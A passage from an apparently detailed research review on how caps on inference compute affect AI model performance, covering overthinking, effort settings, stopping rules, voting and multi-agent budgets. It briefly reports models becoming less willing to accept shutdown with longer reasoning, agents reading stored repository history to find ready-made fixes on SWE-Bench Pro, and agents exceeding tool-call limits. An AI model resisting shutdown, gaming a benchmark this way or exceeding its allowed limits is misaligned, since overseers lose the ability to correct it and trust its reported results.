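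On HealthBench, feedback made no significant difference, even though the model had no way to check its answers there either. The model may lack the medical knowledge to write a better answer even after learning that its first one is poor.

Some of the later successes on Humanity's Last Exam may have been informed guesses, because models kept improving for 12 or 13 submissions and most answers were short. But a user who can test answers could guess in the same way. Raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 15.5 points on this benchmark with feedback and 8.3 without it. How much a cap restricts a model on a given question therefore depends partly on whether the user can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

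### Facts the model never learned

Some questions leave nothing to work out, such as a person's date of birth, which the model either learned in training or did not. McFadyen and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Sprague and colleagues for the idea that extra reasoning helps less in some fields than in others. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested this idea directly on reasoning models in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*.

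Researchers gave 14 models three sets of factual questions, without access to the web or any other source, and varied how long the models reasoned. Longer reasoning improved most models' accuracy little or not at all. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low, with almost no change in accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than two points when its reasoning nearly tripled in length. Longer reasoning also often led models to give wrong answers where they had previously said they did not know.

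The improvements that did appear came only from the first increases in compute. With a budget of 256 reasoning tokens, Google's two Gemini 2.5 models often could not finish. Raising the budget to 1,024 tokens added more than six points on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but doubling it from there added nothing. On FRAMES, whose questions require combining several facts, GPT-5 gained 3 to 5 points between low and medium effort and nothing more at high effort, although it used more than twice as many tokens.

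Zhao and colleagues explain the plateau with an argument from information theory. They consider arbitrary facts, meaning facts that nobody could infer from the question or from general patterns. Write A for the correct answer to such a question, M for the trained model, and Y for whatever the model finally writes. In simplified notation, the bound is

I(A; Y) ≤ I(A; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about the other. The model computes Y from the question and from M, possibly with some random choices along the way, and none of these steps has any contact with the true answer. However long the reasoning, Y cannot reveal more about A than M already did.

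Suppose a model learned in training that someone was born in March but learned nothing about the day. Its best guess would be right about once in 31 times, and a thousand times more reasoning would not improve those odds.

This is one of the few arguments for a limit that holds for any amount of compute. But the limit applies to what a model has stored, and the model may need some reasoning to retrieve it, as the early Gemini gains suggest. The limit also disappears once the model can look up the answer on the web. A search may take only a few thousand tokens, so a cap of the size discussed so far would rarely prevent it.

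The models in this experiment date from 2025, and newer ones may recall facts better with long reasoning. The pattern matches Wang and colleagues' result that cutting the reasoning short lowered scores far more on graduate science questions than on medical exam questions, where recall probably matters more. It may also explain the HealthBench result, though McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the grading model may instead be unable to tell a good answer from a better one, or that their scaffold may suit medical questions badly.

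### Misread images

A model can also make a mistake before it starts to reason. If it miscounts the cups in a photograph, careful reasoning from that count still gives the wrong answer.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) collects 544 questions that are easy for people. One asks how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with it than with text and symbols.

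The 73% partly reflects how the researchers built the test. They kept an initial question only if at least one of five models had failed it, so the test over-represents whatever those models found hard. The 73% is therefore a poor guide to how common perception errors are overall. The finding about extra reasoning matters more here because it concerns how much of the error extra compute can remove.

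Other recent tests also point to perception as a source of failure. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models at questions that need an intuitive reading of an image. It attributed 53% to perception, 41% to failures to infer something the image only implied, and 5% to abstract reasoning. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gave models tools for inspecting scientific images. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%, though Claude made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task. Because these are different models, the comparison cannot show how either would score with more or fewer calls.

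*CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) varied the effort while keeping the model the same. The model sees seven pictures taken inside a simulated apparatus, such as a vehicle cabin containing balloons and pendulums, and must work out which hidden controls produced the changes at each of six steps. An answer counts only if all six steps are right.

On 200 such questions, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59.5% at low effort and 74.0% at high effort. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 15.5% at low effort to 8.0% at high effort. Capping both models at low effort would therefore have lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's score and raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's.

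The effect also varied between apparatuses for the same model. With more effort, Sol's score rose from 40% to 100% on driven pendulums and fell from 70% to 50% on a test of how a material under load changes polarised light. Each apparatus had only ten questions, so the fall of two questions could be chance, but the rise of six is less likely to be.

Lin and colleagues suggest that more effort may draw a model's attention to more details in the image without ensuring that it reads them correctly. On this account, extra reasoning helps a model that reads images accurately to work out what caused what, but leads a model that misreads them to add more false premises. This explanation fits the two models' results, but the experiment did not test it separately.

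Sol's scores suggest that its errors cluster in particular scenes that it misreads. In the main comparison, it got 83.7% of one-step questions and 68.0% of six-step questions right. If it had made independent mistakes at the one-step rate at every step, it would have got only about 34% of the six-step questions right (0.837 to the sixth power). Repeating the attempt helps little if the model misreads the same scene each time.

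Giving a model tools to inspect images does not reliably help either. When Gemini could crop, compare and measure the images, its score on six-step questions rose from 21.5% to 26.0% with one method of using the tools, but fell to 8.0% and 11.0% with two others. Training on examples helped much more. A small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, went from 0.5% to 31.8% after training on simulated episodes from the same apparatuses. At least for that model, training could supply the missing ability.

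### One cap for a general system

The table below shows the estimated effect of the same cap, 1 million tokens per task, on each kind of work described so far. The estimates come from the measured curves and are for the models and scaffolds in those experiments.

| Kind of task | What the measurements suggest about a 1-million-token cap |
|---|---|
| Recalling facts | No effect, since accuracy levelled off within a few thousand tokens |
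| Medical conversations | No effect, since every curve was flat by 16,000 tokens |
| Expert questions without tools | A moderate loss, larger if the user can check answers |
| Research-level mathematics | About 12 points lower than with 10 million tokens |
| Software and command-line work | About a fifth lower than with 10 million tokens, if AISI's 25% is a relative increase |
| A full simulated network attack | No model finishes, since none did with fewer than 30 million tokens |

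A cap that stops the network attack therefore barely restricts the medical advice the same model can give. To restrict medical answers too, the cap would have to be below 16,000 tokens, which would make an agent almost useless for software work.

Some dangerous abilities need little inference compute. If a model learned a dangerous recipe in training, writing it out might take a few hundred tokens, which every practical cap allows. A cap offers more protection against attacks on a company's network, because finding and exploiting a chain of weaknesses takes a long run of actions, each of which the agent can check by seeing whether it worked.

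A developer could set a separate cap for each field, but the software would have to recognise each request's field. Many jobs also mix several kinds of work. Diagnosing a machine fault from photographs may require recalling facts, reading the images correctly and running a long series of tests, and a cap would mostly limit the tests. The cap would affect a user much less if they could run those tests without the model.

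Fields are also a coarse way to divide tasks. All the *CaveBench* questions ask a model to infer hidden causes from pictures, in the same format and with the same scoring rule, yet the effect of extra effort differed between models and apparently between apparatuses. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a benchmark's overall curve can also hide large differences between its tasks.

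## When more compute makes answers worse

In Lin and colleagues' *CaveBench* tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored about half as well at high effort as at low, so an evaluator who tested it only at high effort would have underestimated it. A drop like this can happen because software forces the model to reason longer, because the model reasons at length without being forced, or by chance, since a model's results usually vary between runs. These causes have different consequences for a cap, but many reports of "overthinking" (extra reasoning that makes answers worse) don't distinguish them.

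### Forcing a model to keep reasoning

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, used budget forcing to make three small open models reason for longer and longer on three sets of mathematics problems. For every model and problem set, accuracy rose at first and then fell. The smallest model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, scored 82.2% on GSM8K when it used 385 reasoning tokens on average, 87.3% at 1,100 tokens and 70.3% at 15,980.

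Their explanation is that extra reasoning makes a model's answers more varied. They illustrate it with a simplified case in which answers are points on a line:

expected score = exp(−d² / 2S) / √(2πS)

The score depends on d, the distance between the model's typical answer and the best one, and S, which combines the spread of the model's answers with how forgiving the scoring is. It is highest when S equals d². If the typical answer is far off, more spread helps because some answers land near the target by luck, but once S exceeds d², most of them land too far away. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that the early gains are an illusion.

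They did find that the smallest model's answers became more varied as its reasoning grew longer. But the formula fits the early gain poorly. A model that already gets 82% of the problems right is close to the target on most of them, so d is small there and more spread should only hurt. A simpler explanation for the late fall may be that the forced text is unlike anything the model saw in training.

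Larger models seem to lose less accuracy when given more tokens. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) ran two 32-billion-parameter open models on 60 AIME problems, forcing them to use budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens in steps of 500. The better of the two, a version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 28.2% at 500 tokens, 55.8% at 12,000 and 54.9% at 16,000. Zhou and colleagues call the final drop statistically significant, but on 60 problems 0.9 points is about half of one problem.

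They also recorded the model's answer at every budget to see when it changed a correct one. On one counting problem, it had the right answer, 220, at 4,000 tokens. By 8,000 it had written that it "may have overcounted" and changed the answer to 198. The researchers read 80 such cases. In 54, the model had explicitly reconsidered and rejected a correct answer, and in 16 it had tried another method and made a mistake. They attributed the other ten to degraded output.

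It is less clear how often models abandon correct answers when they reason for longer. From 8,000 tokens onwards, Zhou and colleagues count 61 changes from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. Those changes should have lowered accuracy, yet it rose from 53.8% to 54.9% between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. The cases the researchers read are therefore better evidence than the counts. They show that models do reason their way from correct answers to wrong ones, but not that these losses outweigh the gains.

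### Long reasoning without forcing

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which they expected longer reasoning to make answers worse, and gave them to nine models. In one set-up, they asked each model for a certain amount of reasoning. In the other, they didn't specify a length, sampled five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones.

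The simplest task was counting. A question might begin "You have an apple and an orange", continue with irrelevant probability statements or snippets of Python code, and end by asking how many fruits there are. The answer was always two. With the probability statements, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with little reasoning to between 85% and 90% with a lot. DeepSeek-R1's fell from 70% to 30% when a question contained five distractions, but only when the model chose how long to reason. OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly stable. With the code snippets, Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80%, R1's barely changed, and o3's improved when the researchers asked it to reason for longer.

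The models' written reasoning suggests why. They tried to use everything in the prompt, and the longer they reasoned, the more they returned to the irrelevant parts. They also applied elaborate solutions to trivial questions that resembled familiar puzzles. When a question resembled a famous paradox, o3 did better with more distractions, apparently because these made the paradox harder to recognise.

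Another task was to predict 500 students' grades from details such as study hours, sleep and stress. Study hours were by far the best predictor, but as Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on them and more on sleep and stress, and its errors grew. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got worse, while the open model Qwen3-32B got better. Showing the models eight or sixteen other students with their grades largely removed the problem.

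The third task used 200 logic puzzles in which the clues determine who lives where and owns what. Opus 4, o3 and R1 all did worse in attempts where they reasoned longer without being told how much to reason. In those attempts, they explored possible arrangements without focus and second-guessed valid deductions. The results were less consistent when Gema and colleagues asked for set amounts of reasoning. As the amount increased, Opus 4 improved, declined and then recovered, while o3 improved on the largest puzzles.

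Longer reasoning also reduced the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being shut down, from 60% to 47%, while o3's share rose from 72% to 76%. So an evaluator who tests a model at one reasoning length can't assume that it will behave the same way at others.

Gema and colleagues found no such declines on GSM8K and other standard arithmetic benchmarks. Their tasks therefore show that overthinking can happen but don't establish that it is common.

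Comparing a model's short and long answers to the same question has another weakness. A run may be long because it has already gone wrong, in which case stopping it earlier would not have helped. This may explain why R1's accuracy on the counting questions fell steeply only when the model set its own length. Opus 4's accuracy fell in both set-ups, which is better evidence that length itself caused the drop. Zhou and colleagues also found that accuracy fell from 52.1% in natural runs of 8,000 to 10,000 tokens to 47.3% in runs of 12,000 to 16,000, but models tend to reason longest on the hardest problems.

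### Cutting one run at many points

Researchers can avoid this weakness by cutting a single chain of reasoning at many points and asking for an answer at each. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, did this with six open models on mathematics, science and programming questions. They sampled 16 chains per question, cut each about every 256 tokens and drew 16 answers at every cut. On average, the models wrote 64.3% of their reasoning tokens after accuracy first peaked, and accuracy at the end of the full chain was 9.0 points below the peak.

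The real loss is smaller than 9.0 points, though probably not zero, because the method inflates it. The average chain had about 8,000 tokens and therefore about 32 cuts. If a model's true chance of a right answer stayed at 50% throughout the chain, the best of 32 measurements with 16 answers each would still come out near 75% by luck.

The models also didn't always lose more points when they wrote a larger share of their tokens after the peak. On the MATH problems, they wrote 79% of their tokens after the peak and lost 1.8 points, while on GPQA-Diamond they wrote 61% after the peak and lost 17.0.

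*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) calls extra reasoning "verbose" if the model had a correct answer earlier and still has one at the end, and "harmful" if it had a correct answer but finishes with a wrong one. A tighter cap saves money when the extra reasoning is verbose, and might also raise scores when it is harmful.

In tests that cut its chains of reasoning short, Qwen3, an open model, had the right answer at some point on 77.9% of GPQA questions but finished with it on only 55.8%. On AIME 2025, the figures were 91.7% and 58.3%. Further reasoning therefore made the answer worse on about 22% of GPQA questions and 33% of AIME questions.

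These figures assume a perfect stopping rule that already knows the answer. They also include luck, because a chain that keeps switching its provisional answer among four options will eventually land on the right one. Caldarella and colleagues partly address this second problem. On questions about images, harmful reasoning was more common when the model had to write its own answer (24%) than when it chose from a list (11%), the opposite of what lucky guessing would produce. Another model classified the errors in 4,842 such image cases, mostly as faulty logic or misread pictures and rarely as arithmetic.

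### Effort settings and chance

Most users pick an effort setting and hope that a higher one is better, rather than forcing reasoning or cutting it off. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on four benchmarks: AIME 2026, GPQA-Diamond, the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench, and 44 software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. They tested every setting the models offered except "max" on the four proprietary models, which they left out because of its price.

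On the mathematics and science questions, the top setting was nearly always best or tied for best. This was much less consistent on Terminal-Bench. The table shows the percentage of its 89 tasks that each of four models solved.

| Model | No reasoning | Low | Medium | High | Top setting tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.3 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 62.9 | 70.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.3 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
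| Kimi K3 | – | 77.5 | – | 80.9 | 73.0 |
| Inkling | 42.7 | 31.5 | 29.2 | 36.0 | 37.1 |

Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, improved with each increase in reasoning effort. Sol, a larger OpenAI model, solved 76 tasks at high effort but 73 at extra-high, where it solved five new tasks and failed eight it had solved at high. Inkling, an open model, did best with no reasoning.

Sun and colleagues ran each of these tasks only once per setting, and they warn that such reversals occur at rates comparable to chance. For example, suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving a task at either setting. It will solve the task at the lower setting and fail it at the higher one 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2). Across 40 such tasks, about six would go from solved to failed and another six from failed to solved, even though the setting made no difference. If extra-high effort had no effect on Sol, chance alone would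 produce a split at least as uneven as eight to five 58% of the time.

One analysis used published results from DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks with four runs per task at each setting. Between high and extra-high effort, Claude Sonnet 5 gained 7 tasks and lost 12. A task counted as lost only if all four runs at the higher setting failed. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 36% of the time, so the results are weak evidence that a higher setting makes models worse, though they are good evidence that it doesn't preserve every success of a lower one.

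Other recent tests had similar results. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on company data, raising effort from high to extra-high improved the GPT-6 and Claude models' scores by 1.9 to 11.5 points. The few declines among other models were under two points and within the margin of error. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), high effort raised the overall scores of five models by 2.7 to 5.7 points and lowered that of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 3.7. But all six got worse at handling conflict with a teammate. In 66 matched pairs of runs, the model gave in only at high effort, and in 37 only at the default setting, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

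The largest fall came from a model that ran into a second limit, on the number of steps it could take. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 600 computer tasks in which other agents' reports were outdated or contradictory, and allowed 20 steps per task. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 13.5% of the tasks at low effort and 3.0% at high effort. At high effort it spent most of its tokens on reasoning, repeated itself and ran out of steps on 89% of the tasks. Claude Opus 5, which almost never ran out of steps, rose from 23.5% to 25.2%.

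Something similar may explain part of the decline on Terminal-Bench, where each task has a time limit. Sun and colleagues gave some models more time than others, but kept each model's limit the same at every effort level, so longer reasoning left less time to act. On SWE-Bench Pro, they counted any run that cost more than $5 as a failure.

At higher effort settings, agents also checked their own work more often, whether or not this helped. On SWE-Bench Pro, they also searched for ready-made answers. The software's stored history sometimes contained the correct fix, and Sol read it on 15.9% of the 44 tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high. Its score rose from 61.4% to 77.3% between those settings. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol scored 59.1% at both settings. Most of the apparent gain from compute on these tasks therefore came from finding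 the answer.

A lower reasoning setting does not always use less compute. Sun and colleagues found a case in which GPT-5.6 Luna, on the tasks it solved at every setting, averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, so running it with reasoning off cost 4.6 times as much.

### Why the ceiling cannot fall

None of this makes a higher cap more restrictive than a lower one, because, as noted earlier, a system can leave part of its budget unspent. Let f(b) be the performance of a system that spends b on a task. The best performance within a cap B is

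C(B) = the maximum of f(b) over all b up to B

This maximum cannot fall as B rises, whatever the shape of f. The table shows this maximum for the smallest model in the experiment by Ghosal and colleagues, assuming its three measured points are the only options.

| Average reasoning tokens | Accuracy at that spend, f(b) | Best accuracy at that spend or less, C(B) |
|---|---|---|
| 385 | 82.2% | 82.2% |
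| 1,100 | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| 15,980 | 70.3% | 87.3% |

Overthinking makes it harder to predict what a system will do with a given amount of compute, but it doesn't lower the best accuracy the system can achieve within a cap. Tightening a cap therefore may not reduce capability. Cutting the cap from 15,980 tokens to 1,100 leaves the best achievable accuracy at 87.3%, and it raises accuracy by 17 points for users who had been using the whole allowance.

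An evaluator who tested this model only at 15,980 tokens would report 70.3%, although a user could get 87.3% under the same cap by stopping early. Evaluators can avoid this by testing several budgets up to the cap and taking the highest score. Chance will raise that score slightly, but for a safety limit, overestimating a system is better than underestimating it.

The same reasoning covers repeated attempts. Hariri and colleagues note that choosing the best of N answers can get worse as N grows if the scoring model is imperfect. Suppose a model answers correctly 30% of the time, and that 1% of its attempts are wrong answers which fool the scoring model into ranking them above everything else. The chance of returning a correct answer is then

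0.99^N − 0.69^N

This gives a success rate of 30% with one attempt, 88% with ten, 37% with a hundred and almost zero with a thousand. A user whose cap allows a thousand attempts can still stop at ten and get the 88% rate.

The argument applies only to one unchanged system run at different budgets, so it does not cover a developer who trains a new model under a different cap. It also assumes that the user controls how much compute to use. If a service runs every request at its highest effort, its users get f(B), and raising the cap can make their results worse.

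### Knowing when to stop

Someone has to know which b is best, and this is fairly easy for average performance. An evaluator or a user can measure the curve on practice tasks, find that about 1,100 tokens works best, and stop there on every new question without knowing its answer.

A single stopping point falls well short of the best possible performance, however, because the best place to stop varies by task. On Zhou and colleagues' MATH problems, performance peaked at about 1,000 tokens for the easiest level and about 7,500 for the hardest. Guan and colleagues calculated the best accuracy that different kinds of rule could reach with the same average compute. A rule that sets a separate limit for each question could do at least as well as one that only decides whether to reason at all, and a rule that decides where to stop each reasoning chain could do best. These calculations used the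 measured result of stopping at every possible point, which a real rule would not have. The published stopping methods the team tested fell short of the calculated best accuracy.

Simple stopping rules can backfire. Caldarella and colleagues stopped a reasoning chain as soon as its provisional answer stayed the same for two steps in a row. This shortened the average chain from 17.2 steps to 5.1, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 63.2% and harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 14.1%. Models also did no better overall than random choice when Sun and colleagues asked them to choose an effort setting after reading the task but before answering it.

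One method that works is what Sun and colleagues call naïve laddering. The system attempts the task at the lowest effort and makes a fresh attempt at the highest only if an outside check shows that the first one failed. This keeps every success at low effort, so it avoids the losses that come from using high effort everywhere.

In their data, this approach did at least as well as always using the top setting, for every model on every benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 83.0% to 88.6% while its cost fell by 17%, and Kimi K3's rose from 73.0% to 84.3% while its cost fell by 31%. The four models that became more expensive also solved more tasks. Sun and colleagues calculated these results from runs they had already made and assumed that the check was always right.

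Part of the gain comes from having two attempts. With up to two tries at low effort, Sol solved 59.6% of the DeepSWE tasks at an average cost of $1.69 per task. It solved 76.8% at $3.80 with a low-effort try followed by an extra-high one, and 79.9% at $6.04 with up to two tries at extra-high. So escalating gets most of the benefit of high effort for less money, though not the highest score.

Escalating to higher effort after a failed run also uses more of a cap, since both attempts count toward it. On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Sol solved at every setting, a run cost $0.27 on average at low effort and $1.24 at extra-high. A cap that just covers the extra-high run would have to be about a fifth higher to cover a failed low-effort run as well. Under a tighter cap, the user has to choose between them.

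The method depends most on checking the answer, which is easy for someone attacking a computer network and hard for someone asking for medical advice. If the model overthinks a medical question, the user gets the worse answer, and a lower cap might help.

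## How much the strategy matters at a fixed budget

Besides deciding when to stop, a user with a fixed budget chooses between one long chain of reasoning, several shorter answers with a vote or a verifier, a search over unfinished solutions, and a team of cooperating agents. On some tasks these strategies score about the same, so an evaluator could test any one of them and trust the result, but on others their scores differ by tens of points.

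### One question, five samples

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each sample from a model is right with probability 0.6. Five samples cost the same to generate whatever the user then does with them. Picking one at random gives the right answer 60% of the time. A majority vote succeeds if at least three of the five are right:

10 × 0.6^3 × 0.4^2 + 5 × 0.6^4 × 0.4 + 0.6^5 ≈ 0.68

A perfect checker, which recognises a right answer whenever it sees one, fails only if all five samples are wrong:

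1 − 0.4^5 ≈ 0.99

The same generated tokens therefore give 60%, 68% or 99% accuracy. Voting also helps only if the model is right more often than wrong. If each sample were right with probability 0.4, a vote of five would be right 32% of the time, compared with 40% for a single sample, while the checker would still reach 92%.

The user could instead have spent all the tokens on one chain five times as long. If the longer reasoning raised the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.7, the single chain would succeed more often than the vote but less often than the checker.

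The 99% figure is based on the generous assumption that the model has the same 60% chance on every question. If it always got six questions in ten right and always failed the other four, all three methods would score 60%. The perfect checker is also unrealistic here, because on a two-option question, rejecting the wrong answer also identifies the right one. A checker helps most when checking is much easier than answering, as when a program tests whether a password opens a file.

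### Searching over unfinished solutions

Search can beat sampling when something can check unfinished work. Suppose a problem takes four steps, the model gets each step right half the time, and the budget covers eight steps. The model could use the budget for two complete attempts, each with a one-in-sixteen chance of success, and at least one would succeed 12% of the time. A search that checks every step and retries the wrong ones succeeds if at least four of its eight tries are right, which happens 64% of the time.

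Real searches rarely have a perfect step checker. Hariri and colleagues define the ideal score for an unfinished attempt as the average result of completing it. A system can estimate this score by completing the attempt several times, which uses much of the compute the search saves, or by training a model to predict it, which introduces errors. Dropping an attempt is only safe if the check proves that no completion could be right, as a repeated digit in a sudoku row does. A low score from a trained model doesn't prove this.

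In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) found a signal inside the model that takes less compute to measure. A transformer refines its prediction of each token layer by layer, and some predictions settle only in the last 15% of the layers. Answers with a larger share of these tokens were right more often. The correlation between this share and accuracy averaged 0.69, compared with −0.59 for answer length, though each correlation is based on only five groups of answers.

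The method starts several answers, stops those that look unpromising on this measure early, and combines the rest. It matched or beat an ordinary vote with about half the compute. It needs access to the model's internal layers, so developers and users of open models could apply it, but customers of a closed model could not.

### Choosing among the same 80 answers

In their August 2026 study, Hariri and colleagues sort these methods into three families: extending one attempt, finishing many attempts before comparing them, and searching over unfinished ones. They did not compare the three families at equal compute. Their experiments compare ways of choosing from one fixed set of answers, so the compute used to generate answers is exactly equal, but the compute used by a verifier is not counted. One set contains 80 answers from each of 20 model configurations to each of 120 competition mathematics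 problems. The table shows results for the configuration with the best single-answer score, a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.

| How the system chooses | Problems right, % |
|---|---|
| One answer at random | 75.6 |
| The answer with the highest average probability per token | 65.8 |
| The answer with the highest probability as a whole | 77.5 |
| The most common answer | 78.3 |
| A perfect checker | 91.7 |

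Both probabilities come from the model, so they measure its confidence in what it wrote. Choosing an answer by average confidence did worse than choosing one at random. Voting over 80 answers used 80 times the compute of a single answer and scored less than three points higher.

On 186 newer problems, Hariri and colleagues also had a model grade each answer without seeing the solution. Across four combinations of model and effort setting, the better of voting and grading scored 8 to 16 percentage points below a perfect checker, which would pick a right answer whenever there was one. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, at medium effort, produced at least one right answer to 91.9% of the problems, but the grader picked a right one for only 75.8%.

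The same calculation is much less informative on multiple-choice questions. On 3,600 questions from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test, gpt-oss-20b at high effort averaged 45.0% accuracy and answered 81.9% of the questions correctly at least once in 80 tries. Repeated guessing would also eventually hit the right option, so the higher figure is weak evidence of what the model knows. Hariri and colleagues have released 1,403,520 of their sampled attempts, so other researchers can test new ways of choosing among answers without generating them again.

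### One long run or ten short ones

Let p(b) be the chance that a run with b tokens solves a task. Splitting a budget B into k independent runs is better than one long run if

1 − (1 − p(B/k))^k > p(B)

If one run with the whole budget succeeds half the time, splitting the budget equally among ten runs does better when each shorter run succeeds more than 6.7% of the time. This assumes that someone can pick out a successful run.

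McFadyen and colleagues made this comparison on their five main benchmarks by reanalysing their existing runs. They counted a task as solved if any of the runs solved it. The scores in the table are for the largest budget on each benchmark, which ranged from 5 to 30 million tokens in total.

| Benchmark | One run, % | Ten runs, % | Total budget at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5 | 65.3 | 9 to 10 million tokens |
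| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3 | 70.1 | 23 to 30 million |
| TerminalBench | 65.7 | 72.0 | 5 to 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7 | 60.6 | about 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 50.1 | 78.4 | about 23,000 |

On the first three benchmarks, the model has to read files, run code and fix errors before it can make progress, so a short run often achieves nothing. If a budget of 100 million tokens were split into ten equal runs on *The Last Ones*, all ten would fail, while a single run might succeed. On the other two benchmarks, the model has no tools and loses little by starting again.

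The 19-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam is probably real, at least for a user who can recognise a right answer. McFadyen and colleagues rechecked a sample with two stronger models and found that the original grader had accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers.

The gain of 28 points on HealthBench is more doubtful, because the grader's scores were noisy. They were too high by a wide margin on 17% of the rechecked answers and too low on 18%. A method that keeps the best of ten runs tends to pick runs the grader scored too high, so some of the 28 points probably come from noise. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out, but that is true of an average, not of the highest of ten scores.

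Newer models gained less from splitting the budget across several runs. On FrontierMath, the three newest models scored lower with ten runs than with one, although with only 12 problems the difference could easily be due to chance. The method may also underestimate short runs, because it estimates their scores from longer ones.

The better strategy can change as the budget grows, but not always in the same direction. *Interaction Scaling* found that independent attempts did better at the smaller budget and a single loop of revisions did better at the larger one.

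### Several cooperating agents

Multi-agent systems often outperform a single agent, but they usually use more tokens too. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares the two with the same budget of reasoning tokens, on two sets of questions that require linking several facts. It tests four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro.

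The study tested five ways of organising a team. In the sequential design, a planner breaks the question into steps, a worker handles each step, and another model call combines the results. In the other four, workers take separate subtasks, play different roles such as solver and sceptic, debate each other, or answer independently before a judge picks an answer.

At 500 reasoning tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% across the models and question sets. Debate averaged 38.0%, the sequential design 37.6%, and independent answers with a judge about 31%. A single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best at every budget except the smallest. At that budget, 100 tokens, debate led by 37.0% to 29.0%, but the models hardly reasoned.

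Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with an inequality like the one that limits how well a model can recall facts:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here Y is the correct answer, C is everything a single agent can see, and M is the messages that agents in a team pass to each other. Because the agents write M from C, an agent that reads only M has no more information about Y than one that reads all of C.

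The inequality compares a summary with the text it came from, so it does not rule out that a team writes better reasoning in the first place. It also assumes that the single agent uses everything it has read, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up when a long or cluttered text makes that difficult. Their questions were short, so the result may not carry over to tasks that fill a model's context window several times.

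Equal budgets were also hard to enforce. In a single call, the Gemini models showed much less reasoning than the requested budget allowed, while a team's several calls showed more in total. A team could therefore use more compute and still appear to win on an equal budget. The budgets also excluded prompts and final answers, which a cap on all tokens would count. Teams would probably look worse under such a cap, because the agents read each other's messages.

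### Telling a model its budget

A model can only adapt its strategy to a cap if it knows about the cap. Liu and colleagues tested a web-search agent that made about 14 searches when allowed 100 and almost as many when allowed 30. It followed the same routine at both limits and stopped at the first plausible answer. Showing the agent its remaining budget raised its accuracy by about two points.

*BudgetThinker* (2025) applies the idea to reasoning. It inserts special tokens into the chain of thought to mark how much budget remains, and trains the model to use them. Accuracy rose by 4.2% on average on two sets of competition mathematics problems, but hardly changed on the harder AIME 2024. Models trained with a competing method often stopped reasoning too early and left much of the budget unused.

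A model can know its limit and still exceed it. In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), most models used tools less when each call cost more, but they still systematically exceeded their call limit. In the BAGEN tests, Lin and colleagues asked agents at every step to predict a range for the budget they still needed and to warn if they were unlikely to finish. Stronger agents were only slightly better at this, with a correlation of about 0.35, though training improved their performance.

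Other researchers leave less to the model's judgement. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) includes a prompt that makes an agent state how many tokens its next step will use, then reports how many it used. *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (2026) adds a controller that decides how to use each unit of the remaining budget, then whether revising the answer is worth the risk of making it worse. The controller helped across four question sets and three models, but unevenly, and it could not correct a search that had already gone in the wrong direction.

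### Scaffolds and the ARC puzzles

A scaffold can make a much bigger difference. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it with an adapted set-up and 70.3% with the standard one.

Those two scores don't show whether the budgets were equal. For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, however, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the cost of every run. The budgets were not equal, and the runs with better scores cost less.

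| Reasoning effort | Standard score, % | Adapted score, % | Standard cost, thousand dollars | Adapted cost, thousand dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
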